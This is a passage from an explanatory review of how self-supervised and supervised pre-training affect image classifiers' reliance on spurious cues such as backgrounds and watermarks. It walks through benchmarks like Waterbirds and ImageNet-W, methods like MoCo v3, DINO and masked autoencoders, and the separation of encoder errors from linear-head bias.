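# Self-supervised pre-training, spurious cues and the robustness of image models

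## Spurious cues, distribution shift and how encoders are tested

Self-supervised pre-training prepares a neural network for image recognition without human labels. The network first trains on a task that a program can make from the images alone, such as filling in a hidden part of a photograph. It then trains on labelled examples of what it has to recognise. Supervised pre-training, the older method, starts with photographs that people have already sorted into categories, most often those in ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2020 self-supervised pre-training had become competitive. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) reported a self-supervised network that matched the 76.5% ImageNet accuracy of a standard network trained with labels, although it had to be much larger.

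A classifier in use must also handle photographs from places, cameras and years that its training data did not cover. Researchers call this difference between training data and later data a distribution shift. They call data from the training distribution in-distribution and other data out-of-distribution, or OOD. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) argued that networks pre-trained without labels should withstand shift better because they rely less on cues that only happened to correlate with the label. Testing this requires distinguishing two faults that can produce the same errors. The network may have failed to encode the useful property of the image, or it may have encoded the property but not used it in its final layer.

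### Core and spurious cues

Waterbirds is the standard example of a dataset with a spurious cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new landscapes. A classifier has to separate waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The bird's shape is a core cue, meaning that it determines the label. The background is a spurious cue (also called a "shortcut" or "spurious feature"), meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier can therefore score well by using the background.

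Ordinary data contain spurious cues that nobody planted. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out that most ImageNet photographs labelled "butterfly" also contain flowers, and most of those labelled "tench" show an angler holding the fish. They also describe networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

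An average hides the damage. Take a made-up test set of 1,000 birds, in roughly the proportions of the Waterbirds training data, and a made-up classifier:

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 99% | 693 |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 250 | 96% | 240 |

The average accuracy is 969 out of 1,000, or 96.9%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the accuracy column, here 60%. A classifier that used only the background would get 950 birds right and every bird in the two mixed groups wrong. Its average accuracy would be 95%, less than two points lower, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

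Real results look much like the invented ones. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, already pre-trained on ImageNet, and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four sizes but attach them to the groups in reverse order.) To have enough test images from the rare groups, Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. They then weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions to get the average. Some authors instead give every group equal weight, which would turn the 96.9% above into 82.5%.

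Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to how a model is trained. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%, while *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% while average accuracy stayed at 93.8%. A gap of a few points between two papers therefore means little, and methods are best compared within one study that uses one training recipe.

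CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is the other common benchmark. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious cue is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 44% show non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and about 1% blond men. The cue works differently than in Waterbirds because most women in the collection are not blond either, so a classifier given only the person's gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time. A classifier that also sees the hair can use gender to discount blond hair on a man. The network of Sagawa and colleagues averaged 94.8% accuracy but got only 41.1% in its worst group.

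### Kinds of shift

Waterbirds and CelebA test how models perform when a correlation in the training data no longer holds. In Waterbirds, a waterbird in a forest looks the same in training and testing, but the test changes how often each pairing of bird and background occurs, or how much weight it gets in the evaluation.

A change of domain is a different problem from a spurious cue. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the classifier has to decide whether the centre of a small patch contains tumour. In the version used in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in real use, the domains are hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 patches from three hospitals and an out-of-distribution test set of 85,054 patches from a different one. What counts as tumour is the same at every hospital, but hospitals stain their tissue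 differently, and staining is the main source of variation in the data. Even if stain did not predict the label in training, the classifier can fail because the new hospital's slides produce feature values it has never encountered. Shi and colleagues also built versions of such datasets in which hospital and label are correlated during training, so that the test combines a change of domain with a correlation that no longer holds.

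Image corruption, such as noise or blur, degrades the picture without changing the subject or its surroundings. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.0% on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs and 39.8% on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version.

Robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. The same paper includes a ResNet-50 trained on images in which style transfer had replaced the natural textures. When shape and texture conflict, this network classifies by shape 81.4% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On corrupted photographs, however, it scores 38.1%, slightly below the ordinary network. Corruption lowers its score by less, but only because it also does worse on clean photographs, where it scores 60.3%.

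### Encoder, head and pre-training

An image classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an image into a vector of features, which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50. The head, usually a single linear layer, computes a weighted sum of the features for each label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Given a photo of a bird on water, an encoder may produce some features that respond to the bird and others that respond to the water. The head's weights determine how much each feature affects the prediction.

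Supervised pre-training trains an encoder and a head together on labels provided by people. The user then discards the head and keeps the encoder for another task. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that this labelling often reduces everything in an image to one concept from a fixed list. Self-supervised pre-training instead derives its target from the image, and most current methods belong to one of three families.

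Contrastive learning trains the encoder to recognise two altered copies of one image as a pair. In SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, a program makes two views of every photograph in a batch by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. The encoder and a small extra network, the projection head, turn each view into a vector. The loss pulls the two views of one photograph together and pushes all other views in the batch away. With 4,096 photographs in a batch, the loss contrasts each pair with 8,190 other views. After training, the user discards the projection head. This objective also allows a shortcut, because crops of one photograph have similar colours and a colour histogram can be enough to match them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues found strong recolouring essential. Raising it from one-eighth to full strength increased their ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered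 the accuracy of a network trained on labels by about a point. The choice of alterations therefore helps determine which cues the encoder keeps.

Self-distillation drops the comparison with other images. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, two networks of identical design receive different crops of one photograph, and one network, the student, trains to reproduce the output of the other, the teacher. The teacher receives only large crops, whereas the student also gets small ones, so it has to infer the whole from a part. No gradient reaches the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, DINO centres the teacher's output, which keeps any one dimension from dominating, and sharpens it, which keeps it from becoming uniform. The teacher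 stays better than the student throughout training. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, reports that this advantage disappears if the teacher is just a periodic copy of the student. DINO is best known in combination with the vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention. The review also reports that attention maps from the DINO-trained transformer outline objects better than those from a label-trained one, scoring 45.9 against 27.3 on a standard measure of overlap. The DINO-trained transformer therefore has information it could use to separate a bird from its background.

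Reconstruction methods train a network to rebuild an image. A classical autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The masked autoencoder, introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), hides a random 75% of an image's patches, passes the rest through a vision transformer encoder, and uses a light decoder to predict the missing pixels. So much of the image is missing that copying neighbouring patches no longer works well. After pre-training, users discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole images. Masking also largely replaces the cropping and recolouring used in contrastive learning. Without cropping or recolouring, the method still reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 84.9% with random crops.

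CLIP often appears in comparisons with self-supervised image encoders, but it learns from captions as well as images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The encoders learn to match each image in a batch with its caption. The loss is contrastive, but it pairs each image with a caption instead of a second view of the same image, and the caption usually names what is in the picture. CLIP can classify images without a fitted head. The text encoder turns the class names into vectors, and the image is assigned the name whose vector is closest to its own. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP used this way was much more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. That result cannot be credited to self-supervision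 on images alone, because CLIP also learned from language and had no head fitted to a biased training set.

### Three ways to test an encoder

A linear probe freezes the encoder and fits a new linear head on the labelled training data. This is the usual way to evaluate self-supervised encoders, and it is reasonable when the data are clean. But if the training data are biased, the head learns from the biased examples too. Shi and colleagues separate the head's effect from the encoder's by fitting another head on a small amount of out-of-distribution data. In an invented example, a classifier scores 95% on in-distribution data and 60% on shifted data, and refitting only the head on shifted data raises the 60% to 88%. Of the 35-point drop, Shi and colleagues call the 28 points that the new head recovers the linear head bias, and the remaining 7 the shift sensitivity. They use shift sensitivity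 to compare encoders.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that a head prefers the wrong cue over a better one partly because of the usual penalty on large weights. Let λₖ be the variance of the features along direction k, and vₖ the weight that the head places on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The penalty is then proportional to the sum of vₖ²/λₖ, so relying on a high-variance direction adds less to it. If the background direction has 25 times the variance of the bird direction, the same reliance adds a twenty-fifth as much. Whitening removes this difference by rescaling the features so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without changing the encoder, so the plain probe's score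 was at least that far below what the encoder's features allow. Whitening made no significant difference on a text benchmark; spurious directions often have high variance, but not always.

A linear probe also misses information that a linear layer cannot extract. Kaiming He and colleagues got 73.5% accuracy from a linear probe on their masked autoencoder, and 81.0% when they retrained only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, was more accurate than the masked autoencoder on the linear probe but less accurate when they tuned one or more blocks. Ranking the families by linear probe therefore favours those whose information is easier for a linear layer to extract.

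Balanced head retraining also leaves the encoder frozen, but it fits the head on data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They train a whole network on the biased data as usual, discard its head, and cut every group of held-out images down to the size of the smallest. They then fit a logistic regression on these images as the new head, with a penalty that encourages it to drop irrelevant features. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets to use more of the available images, and average the weights. This sharply raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Background no longer predicts the label in the balanced data, so the head can succeed only if the features carry information about the bird.

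*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses DFR to measure what an encoder has learned. Worst-group accuracy after DFR shows how well a linear head can decode the core cue. The paper also fits a head to predict the background instead of the bird, which measures how much of the spurious cue the encoder retains. For both measurements, someone must first identify and label the spurious cue. A user who does not know about the cue cannot balance the data against it, and may get far lower worst-group accuracy from the same encoder.

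Fine-tuning continues training the entire network, encoder included, on the labelled task. It shows how well the model performs when a practitioner adapts all of it, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about pre-training because the features change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared it with linear probing on ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate in distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate out of distribution (59% against 66%). In the simplified linear network that the paper analyses, training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training images. The head adapts to the changed features and then makes errors on unfamiliar images, whose features have partly stayed the same. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning the whole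 network improved out-of-distribution accuracy by about ten points over plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still beat linear probing under shift when the pre-trained features were weaker or the shift was small. A score after fine-tuning may therefore misrepresent the pre-trained features, because tuning can damage good features or add useful ones.

### The claim in two forms

The claim that self-supervised encoders are more robust to spurious cues can mean that their features contain less information about those cues. The argument would be that training with labels rewards encoding the background because the background predicts the label, and that training without labels removes that particular reward. If so, a head trained to identify the background should do worse on a self-supervised encoder than on a label-trained one. A linear probe should also be fairly robust, even when fitted on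 biased data, because the features would contain little background information for it to use.

The claim can also mean that the encoder represents more core cues alongside the spurious ones, which is closer to what Shi and colleagues argue. They call supervised objectives target-driven. When two cues predict the label equally well, an encoder can satisfy such an objective by representing only one. Self-supervised objectives are input-driven and favour features that capture as much of the image as possible, whether or not they help predict a label. On this account, a self-supervised encoder represents both the bird and the water. A head fitted on biased data could still rely on the water, so the advantage might appear only after the head is retrained on balanced data.

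## Chen, Xie and He (2021): self-supervised vision transformers

Researchers developed SimCLR and similar methods mainly on convolutional networks such as the ResNet-50. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, studied what happens when the same kind of training is applied to vision transformers. They used MoCo v3, a contrastive method whose name is short for "momentum contrast", to pre-train transformers of four sizes on the ImageNet training photographs without the labels. Most of their experiments use ViT-B, which has 86 million parameters, and some use ViT-L, which has 304 million. (A different 2021 paper, by Chen, Luo and Li, often goes by the same short name. It concerns useful features that contrastive training drops.)

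### How MoCo v3 works

Like SimCLR, MoCo v3 makes two randomly altered views of each photograph. The query encoder turns one view into a vector q, the query, and the key encoder turns the other into a vector k, the key. The method rescales both 256-number vectors to length 1. Each query has one positive key, k⁺, made from the other view of the same photograph. Its negative keys, k⁻, come from the other photographs in the batch, so a batch of 4,096 photographs gives each query 4,095 negatives.

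Training minimises a loss called InfoNCE, which is low when the query is much closer to its positive key than to the negatives:

L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ]

Here q·k is the dot product of the two vectors, which measures their similarity and ranges from −1 to 1 because both have length 1. The sum Σ runs over all the negative keys. The temperature τ, which Chen, Xie and He set to 0.2, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the positive key's share of the total, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that share.

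An invented query with three negatives shows the calculation:

| Key | Similarity q·k | Divided by τ = 0.2 | Exponential | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 4 | 54.60 | 83.1% |
| Negative 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 7.39 | 11.2% |
| Negative 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.72 | 4.1% |
| Negative 3 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.5% |

The exponentials add up to 65.71, and the loss is −log(0.831), or 0.185. Training pushes each negative away from the query in proportion to its share, so it pushes the first negative more than seven times as hard as the third. If the first negative were as similar to the query as the positive key, at 0.8, the positive's share would fall from 83.1% to 48.4% and the loss would rise to 0.727.

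Suppose the query comes from a photo of a duck on a lake, and the first negative from a photo of a gull on a similar lake. An encoder that recorded only the water would give the two photos nearly the same vector, and the loss would be high. To lower the loss, the encoder must record something that differs between the photos, which could be the bird but could also be the shoreline or the light.

MoCo v3 uses a symmetrised loss. It compares the query from the first view with the key from the second, then the query from the second view with the key from the first, and adds the two losses.

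Only the query encoder learns by gradient descent. After each step, every weight in the key encoder becomes 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the matching weight in the query encoder. The keys therefore change slowly, like the output of the teacher in DINO. When Chen, Xie and He copied the query encoder's weights into the key encoder at every step instead, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.5% to 74.3%. The query encoder also ends in a small prediction head that the key encoder lacks, and removing it lowered accuracy by one point.

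### Training failures that go unnoticed

Much of the paper is about unstable training. A ViT-B trained for 100 passes through ImageNet reached 72.6% accuracy with batches of about 2,000 photographs, 72.2% with 4,000 and 69.7% with 6,000. None of these runs crashed, but when Chen, Xie and He measured accuracy every few dozen steps, they saw sudden dips in the runs with large batches. They suspect that training partly restarted at each dip and then recovered from a worse position. The final accuracy was typically one to three points lower than it could have been, and a researcher would not notice this without a more stable run for comparison. Repeating a run did not reveal the problem either, because second runs often differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

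The dips followed spikes in the gradient, which appeared in the first layer and reached the last layers tens of steps later. In a vision transformer, the first layer is the patch projection, which converts each image patch into a vector. Chen, Xie and He froze this layer at its random starting values. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 numbers, and the layer's output also has 768, so a random projection can preserve all the information in the patch. Freezing the layer raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 points at three increasing learning rates. It also raised accuracy by 0.8 points for SimCLR and by 1.3 for BYOL, another self-supervised method. Training could still become unstable if the learning rate was too high.

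For anyone comparing pre-training methods, this means that a small deficit may come from a partly failed run and not from the method.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and on new datasets

In the linear-probe test, MoCo v3 reached 76.7% on ImageNet with ViT-B, 77.6% with ViT-L and 78.1% with ViT-H, which has 632 million parameters. In earlier work, ViT-L trained on ImageNet's labels reached 76.5%, less than the smaller ViT-B trained on the same labels. Chen, Xie and He infer from this contrast that self-supervised learning is "less prone to over-fitting".

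The supervised baseline was weak, however. Chen, Xie and He note that stronger regularisation could reduce over-fitting in supervised transformers. DeiT, a supervised recipe with such regularisation, reached 81.8% with the smaller ViT-B. MoCo v3 outperformed DeiT only after fine-tuning on the ImageNet labels, when its ViT-B reached 83.2%.

Chen, Xie and He then fine-tuned the pre-trained networks on four smaller datasets. The comparison is with networks of the same size pre-trained on ImageNet labels:

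| Dataset | ViT-B, supervised | ViT-B, MoCo v3 | ViT-L, supervised | ViT-L, MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 91.1% |
| Oxford Flowers | 89.5% | 97.7% | 89.7% | 98.6% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 93.8% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

With ViT-B, self-supervised pre-training gained 8.2 points on Flowers and lost 0.6 on Pets. The large gain on Flowers depends on the baseline too. Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Backbones*, fine-tuned many publicly available encoders under one protocol. On Flowers, their label-trained ViT-B scored 94.0% and MoCo v3 scored 94.5%, a gap of only half a point. The gap was larger in recognising aircraft models, where MoCo v3 scored 71.6% and the label-trained network 62.0%. With the smaller ViT-S, the label-trained network scored higher on both datasets, by more than 12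 points on Flowers.

A vision transformer normally receives information about where each patch lies in the image. When Chen, Xie and He removed this information, leaving the network with an unordered set of patches, linear-probe accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 74.9%. They conclude that the model has not made good use of position. An object's overall shape depends on how its parts are arranged, so this result is a reason not to assume that high ImageNet accuracy comes from recognising shape. It does not show which cues the network used instead.

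### What transfer accuracy leaves open

Chen, Xie and He do not test distribution shift or spurious cues. Their results support the narrower conclusion that self-supervised vision transformers can train well and that the features can transfer well to other labelled datasets. The advantage over supervised pre-training applies when both methods use the same images. Chen, Xie and He acknowledge that supervised pre-training on much larger datasets can give better transfer results.

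For transfer to Flowers, the network is fine-tuned on labelled photographs from the same collection as the test photographs. The result therefore doesn't measure robustness to distribution shift, even though the photographs differ from ImageNet. If one species usually appears against dark leaves in the training images, it will usually appear against dark leaves in the test images too, so a classifier that relies on the leaves can score well. To detect that reliance, a researcher would have to change the background while keeping the flower.

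Resistance to over-fitting also does not imply resistance to spurious cues. A network over-fits when it learns details of its training images that do not recur in new images from the same source. Spurious cues do recur in those new images, so they help on an ordinary test set. A classifier could rely entirely on backgrounds and still be as accurate on test images as on training images.

Goldblum and colleagues tested encoders, including MoCo v3, under distribution shift. They tested ImageNet classifiers on sketches, artistic renditions, unusually difficult photographs and a newly collected test set, and they tested classifiers trained on computer-generated images on real ones. Across their whole benchmark, self-supervised ViT-B encoders did better than a ViT-B pre-trained on labels for the same 1.3 million images, but worse than one pre-trained on labels for the full ImageNet-21k, which has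 over 14 million. Scores on different tasks were strongly correlated, so an encoder that does well under shift may simply be more accurate in general. None of these tests separates an object from a cue that usually appears with it.

### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looked for spurious cues more directly. They compared three ViT-B/16 networks, which divide images into patches 16 pixels wide. One had supervised training, one had DINO pre-training and one was a masked autoencoder (MAE). They did not test MoCo v3.

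A ViT-B/16 divides an ImageNet photograph into 196 patches, each of which becomes a token, the unit of input to a transformer. Kang and colleagues removed one token at a time and measured its influence as the fall in the network's confidence in the correct label. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so they could omit a patch instead of painting it grey or black, which can itself mislead a network.

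They then used the boxes human annotators had drawn around the labelled objects. The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index, or M-TSI, divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest influence inside it. Suppose a network is 90% confident that a photograph shows a duck. Removing the most influential patch inside the box lowers this confidence to 80%, and removing the most influential patch outside it, a patch of water, lowers it to 84%. The influences are 0.10 and 0.06, so the M-TSI is 0.6. A value above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second index, the A-TSI, uses average influences instead of maximums.

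Kang and colleagues first excluded 11,221 validation images in which the box covered nearly everything. All three networks classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one network got the other 12,458 wrong. The averages were:

| Images | Index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three correct | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| All three correct | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
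| At least one wrong | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| At least one wrong | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On the images that all three networks classified correctly, DINO relied much less on patches outside the box than the supervised network did, while the masked autoencoder relied on them slightly more. The masked autoencoder was also trained without labels, so the lack of labels cannot by itself explain DINO's low scores. On the harder images, the differences were small.

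The index measures spurious cues indirectly, and the box may leave out legitimate evidence. For example, "space bar" was among the three highest-scoring classes for every network, and the rest of the keyboard lies outside the space bar's box. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they have not checked the index against images with known spurious cues. Using exact object outlines instead of boxes usually changed the scores by less than 0.05.

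Removing single patches can also fail to reveal that a network relies on a large background. If a lake fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, and confidence may barely change even when the network depends on the lake. Removing even the most influential patch lowered confidence by an average of only 0.06 in the supervised network, 0.05 in DINO and 0.03 in the masked autoencoder, so the index is often a ratio of two small numbers. The index should work better for cues that occupy few patches. Kang and colleagues found that the most influential patches in several photographs lay on a watermark.

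### The watermark test, ImageNet-W

Watermarks were already a known problem in ImageNet. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that many training photographs in the "carton" class have Chinese text across the centre, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation photographs of cartons do. A supervised ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of images overall.

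Li and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-W, by printing semi-transparent Chinese characters across the centre of every validation image. They measured how much overall accuracy fell and how much accuracy on cartons rose. They also measured reliance on backgrounds with ImageNet-9, an existing test made by pasting objects onto other backgrounds. Its score is the accuracy lost when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Three of their networks share the ViT-B/16 architecture and trained only on ImageNet:

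| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost with watermark | Points gained on cartons | Points lost with random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.1% | 6.7 | 26 | 5.4 |
| MoCo v3, linear probe | 76.7% | 16.0 | 22 | 7.8 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 4.6 | 24 | 4.5 |

MoCo v3 lost more than twice as much accuracy to the watermark as the supervised network, and was also more sensitive to backgrounds. The masked autoencoder did slightly better than the supervised network on both. These results fit poorly with the general claim that self-supervised transformers ignore spurious cues. They also differ from those of Kang and colleagues, who found that the masked autoencoder did slightly worse than the supervised network on correctly classified images.

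Mistaking things for cartons explains only part of the 16-point loss. The watermark raised the average probability that MoCo v3 gave to "carton" by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the supervised network. On real cartons MoCo v3 gained slightly less than the supervised network, but the difference is only two of ImageNet's 50 validation images for that class. Other classes may be involved, since *Mark My Words* (2023) identified many more ImageNet classes that Chinese watermarks affect in all the networks it studied. The text may also disturb the features. The choice of characters matters a great deal. Those in ImageNet-W lowered a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.6 points, whereas the Chinese numerals from one to six lowered it by 6.1.

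The three networks also differ in how they learned to classify. MoCo v3 had only a linear head fitted to its frozen encoder, whereas the other two used labels to train every layer. Li and colleagues tested one encoder, SWAG (a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images), both ways. It lost 7.8 points to the watermark and 10.4 to random backgrounds with a linear probe, but 5.4 and 4.4 with fine-tuning. The six-point difference on backgrounds is larger than the gap between MoCo v3 and the supervised network, so the background result is weak evidence about pre-training. The watermark gap is harder to explain this way, because fine-tuning reduced SWAG's drop by only 2.3 points.

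The watermark result reverses with a ResNet-50, where MoCo v3 lost 20.7 points and the supervised network lost 26.7. Both orderings held when Li and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of photographs. Whether MoCo v3 is more or less sensitive to watermarks than supervised training seems to depend on the network it trains.

*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the watermark test for newer encoders, including DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer trained on far more images. It prints class names such as "church" over photographs, using the matching name on each training image, so the experimenter controls the spurious cue.

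A good score on one cue does not guarantee a good score on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a supervised ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs with two planted cues, the background and a watermark. Training against the background cue alone reduced accuracy on the group that tests the watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and training against the watermark alone reduced accuracy on the background group from 91.9% to 86.2%. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in many methods and named their paper after it. They also report that the masked autoencoder did well on watermarks and backgrounds but lost more accuracy than the supervised ViT-B/16 when style transfer replaced the textures (65.2 points against 62.6). However, it started from a higher score, and both networks ended at about 18.5%.

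All these scores measure an encoder and a head together, and the heads were trained on ImageNet, which includes watermarked cartons. To separate the two parts, Li and colleagues froze the encoder of a supervised ResNet-50 and retrained only the head, adding random watermarks to training images of every class. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 76.3%. The encoder had therefore kept most of the information needed to recognise the objects under the text, but the original head had not made proper use of it. On a frozen masked autoencoder, a set of heads trained to rely less on watermarks, textures and backgrounds reduced the watermark drop from 4.6 points to 2.5 and the gain on cartons from 24 points to 6. Li and colleagues did not retrain the head of MoCo v3, so its 16-point drop could come from the encoder, the head or both.

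## Two cues for one label: the experiments of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, designed experiments to separate an encoder's errors from those of its head. They trained some encoders with labels and others without, using images in which two cues predict the label equally well, then checked which cues a linear head could recover from the features.

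### Why labels may teach only one cue

Suppose every training image consists of a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Images with a 0 always show a car, and images with a 1 always show a plane. A network that can recognize the digit predicts every label correctly, so a target-driven objective, as Shi and colleagues call it, does not require the network to learn what a car looks like.

Once a network has learned the first cue, the gradient for learning the second is small. Supervised training usually minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and each training step changes the weight on a feature in proportion to 1 − p. With two classes, p starts near 0.5, so 1 − p is also about 0.5. The digit is easier to learn than the photograph, so the network learns it first. When the digit has raised p to 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01, and updates to the weights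 on the photograph's features are 50 times smaller than at the start. At 0.999 they are 500 times smaller. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, makes the same argument about pictures of cows, where a network gains little from attending to the cow if there is always grass in the picture.

Large networks do behave this way. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) introduced such images and called them MNIST-CIFAR, after the collections that supply the digits and the photographs. In their version, 0 goes with cars and 1 with trucks. They trained four standard architectures, including a ResNet-50, to predict the labels. All four reached 100% accuracy, and replacing the photographs at random did not change their predictions. The photographs could also be learned, since one of the architectures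 reached 95.4% accuracy with the photographs alone.

Training without labels uses input-driven objectives, which should preserve both cues. An autoencoder has to rebuild both halves of the image, so leaving out the photograph increases its error. SimCLR has to tell apart the many images in its batch that contain the same digit, and it can use the photographs to do so.

This reasoning is weaker for SimCLR than for the autoencoder. Handwritten zeros differ in slant and thickness, so SimCLR could distinguish images by the handwriting and still ignore the photographs. The reasoning is weaker still for BYOL and SimSiam, two self-supervised methods that match views of one image without comparing it to other images. An encoder could in principle match the views using the digit alone. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the features retain information about the photograph.

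### Eight algorithms and two heads

Shi and colleagues compared eight training algorithms. SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam are self-supervised in the sense used so far. Four are autoencoders, one classical and three probabilistic (VAE, β-VAE and IWAE). The probabilistic ones encode an image as a distribution instead of a single point. The eighth is ordinary supervised training. All eight used the same set of image alterations to keep the comparison fair. Every encoder was trained on the biased dataset, so those trained without labels also saw images in which the two cues always went together.

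Two of the six datasets, MNIST-CIFAR and the coloured shapes of CdSprites, are artificial. Two others, the tissue images of Camelyon17 and the satellite images of FMoW, come from the WILDS benchmark. Shi and colleagues made the last two by selecting images from Camelyon17 and FMoW so that the hospital or the region predicted the label. They named these versions Camelyon17-CS and FMoW-CS, for "controllable shift".

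After training each encoder they froze it and fitted two linear heads. The ordinary head learned from in-distribution data, with the spurious correlation intact. The refitted head learned from a separate set of OOD data. This gives three accuracies:

- I, the accuracy of the ordinary head on in-distribution test data
- O, the accuracy of the ordinary head on OOD test data
- R, the accuracy of the refitted head on OOD test data

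The drop that a user would see is I − O. Adding and subtracting R splits it in two:

I − O = (R − O) + (I − R) = b + s

Here b is the linear head bias and s is the shift sensitivity. Shi and colleagues report R, b and s for each encoder, and the other two accuracies can be calculated as O = R − b and I = R + s. O matters because it is the accuracy of a classifier built using only the biased data.

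### Digits above photographs

In their MNIST-CIFAR experiment, Shi and colleagues paired 0 with cars and 1 with planes. In the OOD data they paired digits and photographs at random, and asked the classifier to identify the photograph. Guessing would score 50%. The averages for each family of algorithms, with I and O worked out from the published figures, were:

| Encoder | I: in-distribution | O: OOD, ordinary head | R: OOD, refitted head | Head bias b | Shift sensitivity s |
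|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoders | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% | 0.8 | 47.6 |

With the ordinary head, all three classifiers fail completely. The self-supervised ones lose 48.5 points and the supervised one loses 48.4, so a user who trained on the biased images and deployed the result would see no difference between them. Refitting the head recovers 34.8 points with the self-supervised features but almost none with the supervised ones. The self-supervised encoders had kept information about the photograph, but the ordinary head relied on the digit instead.

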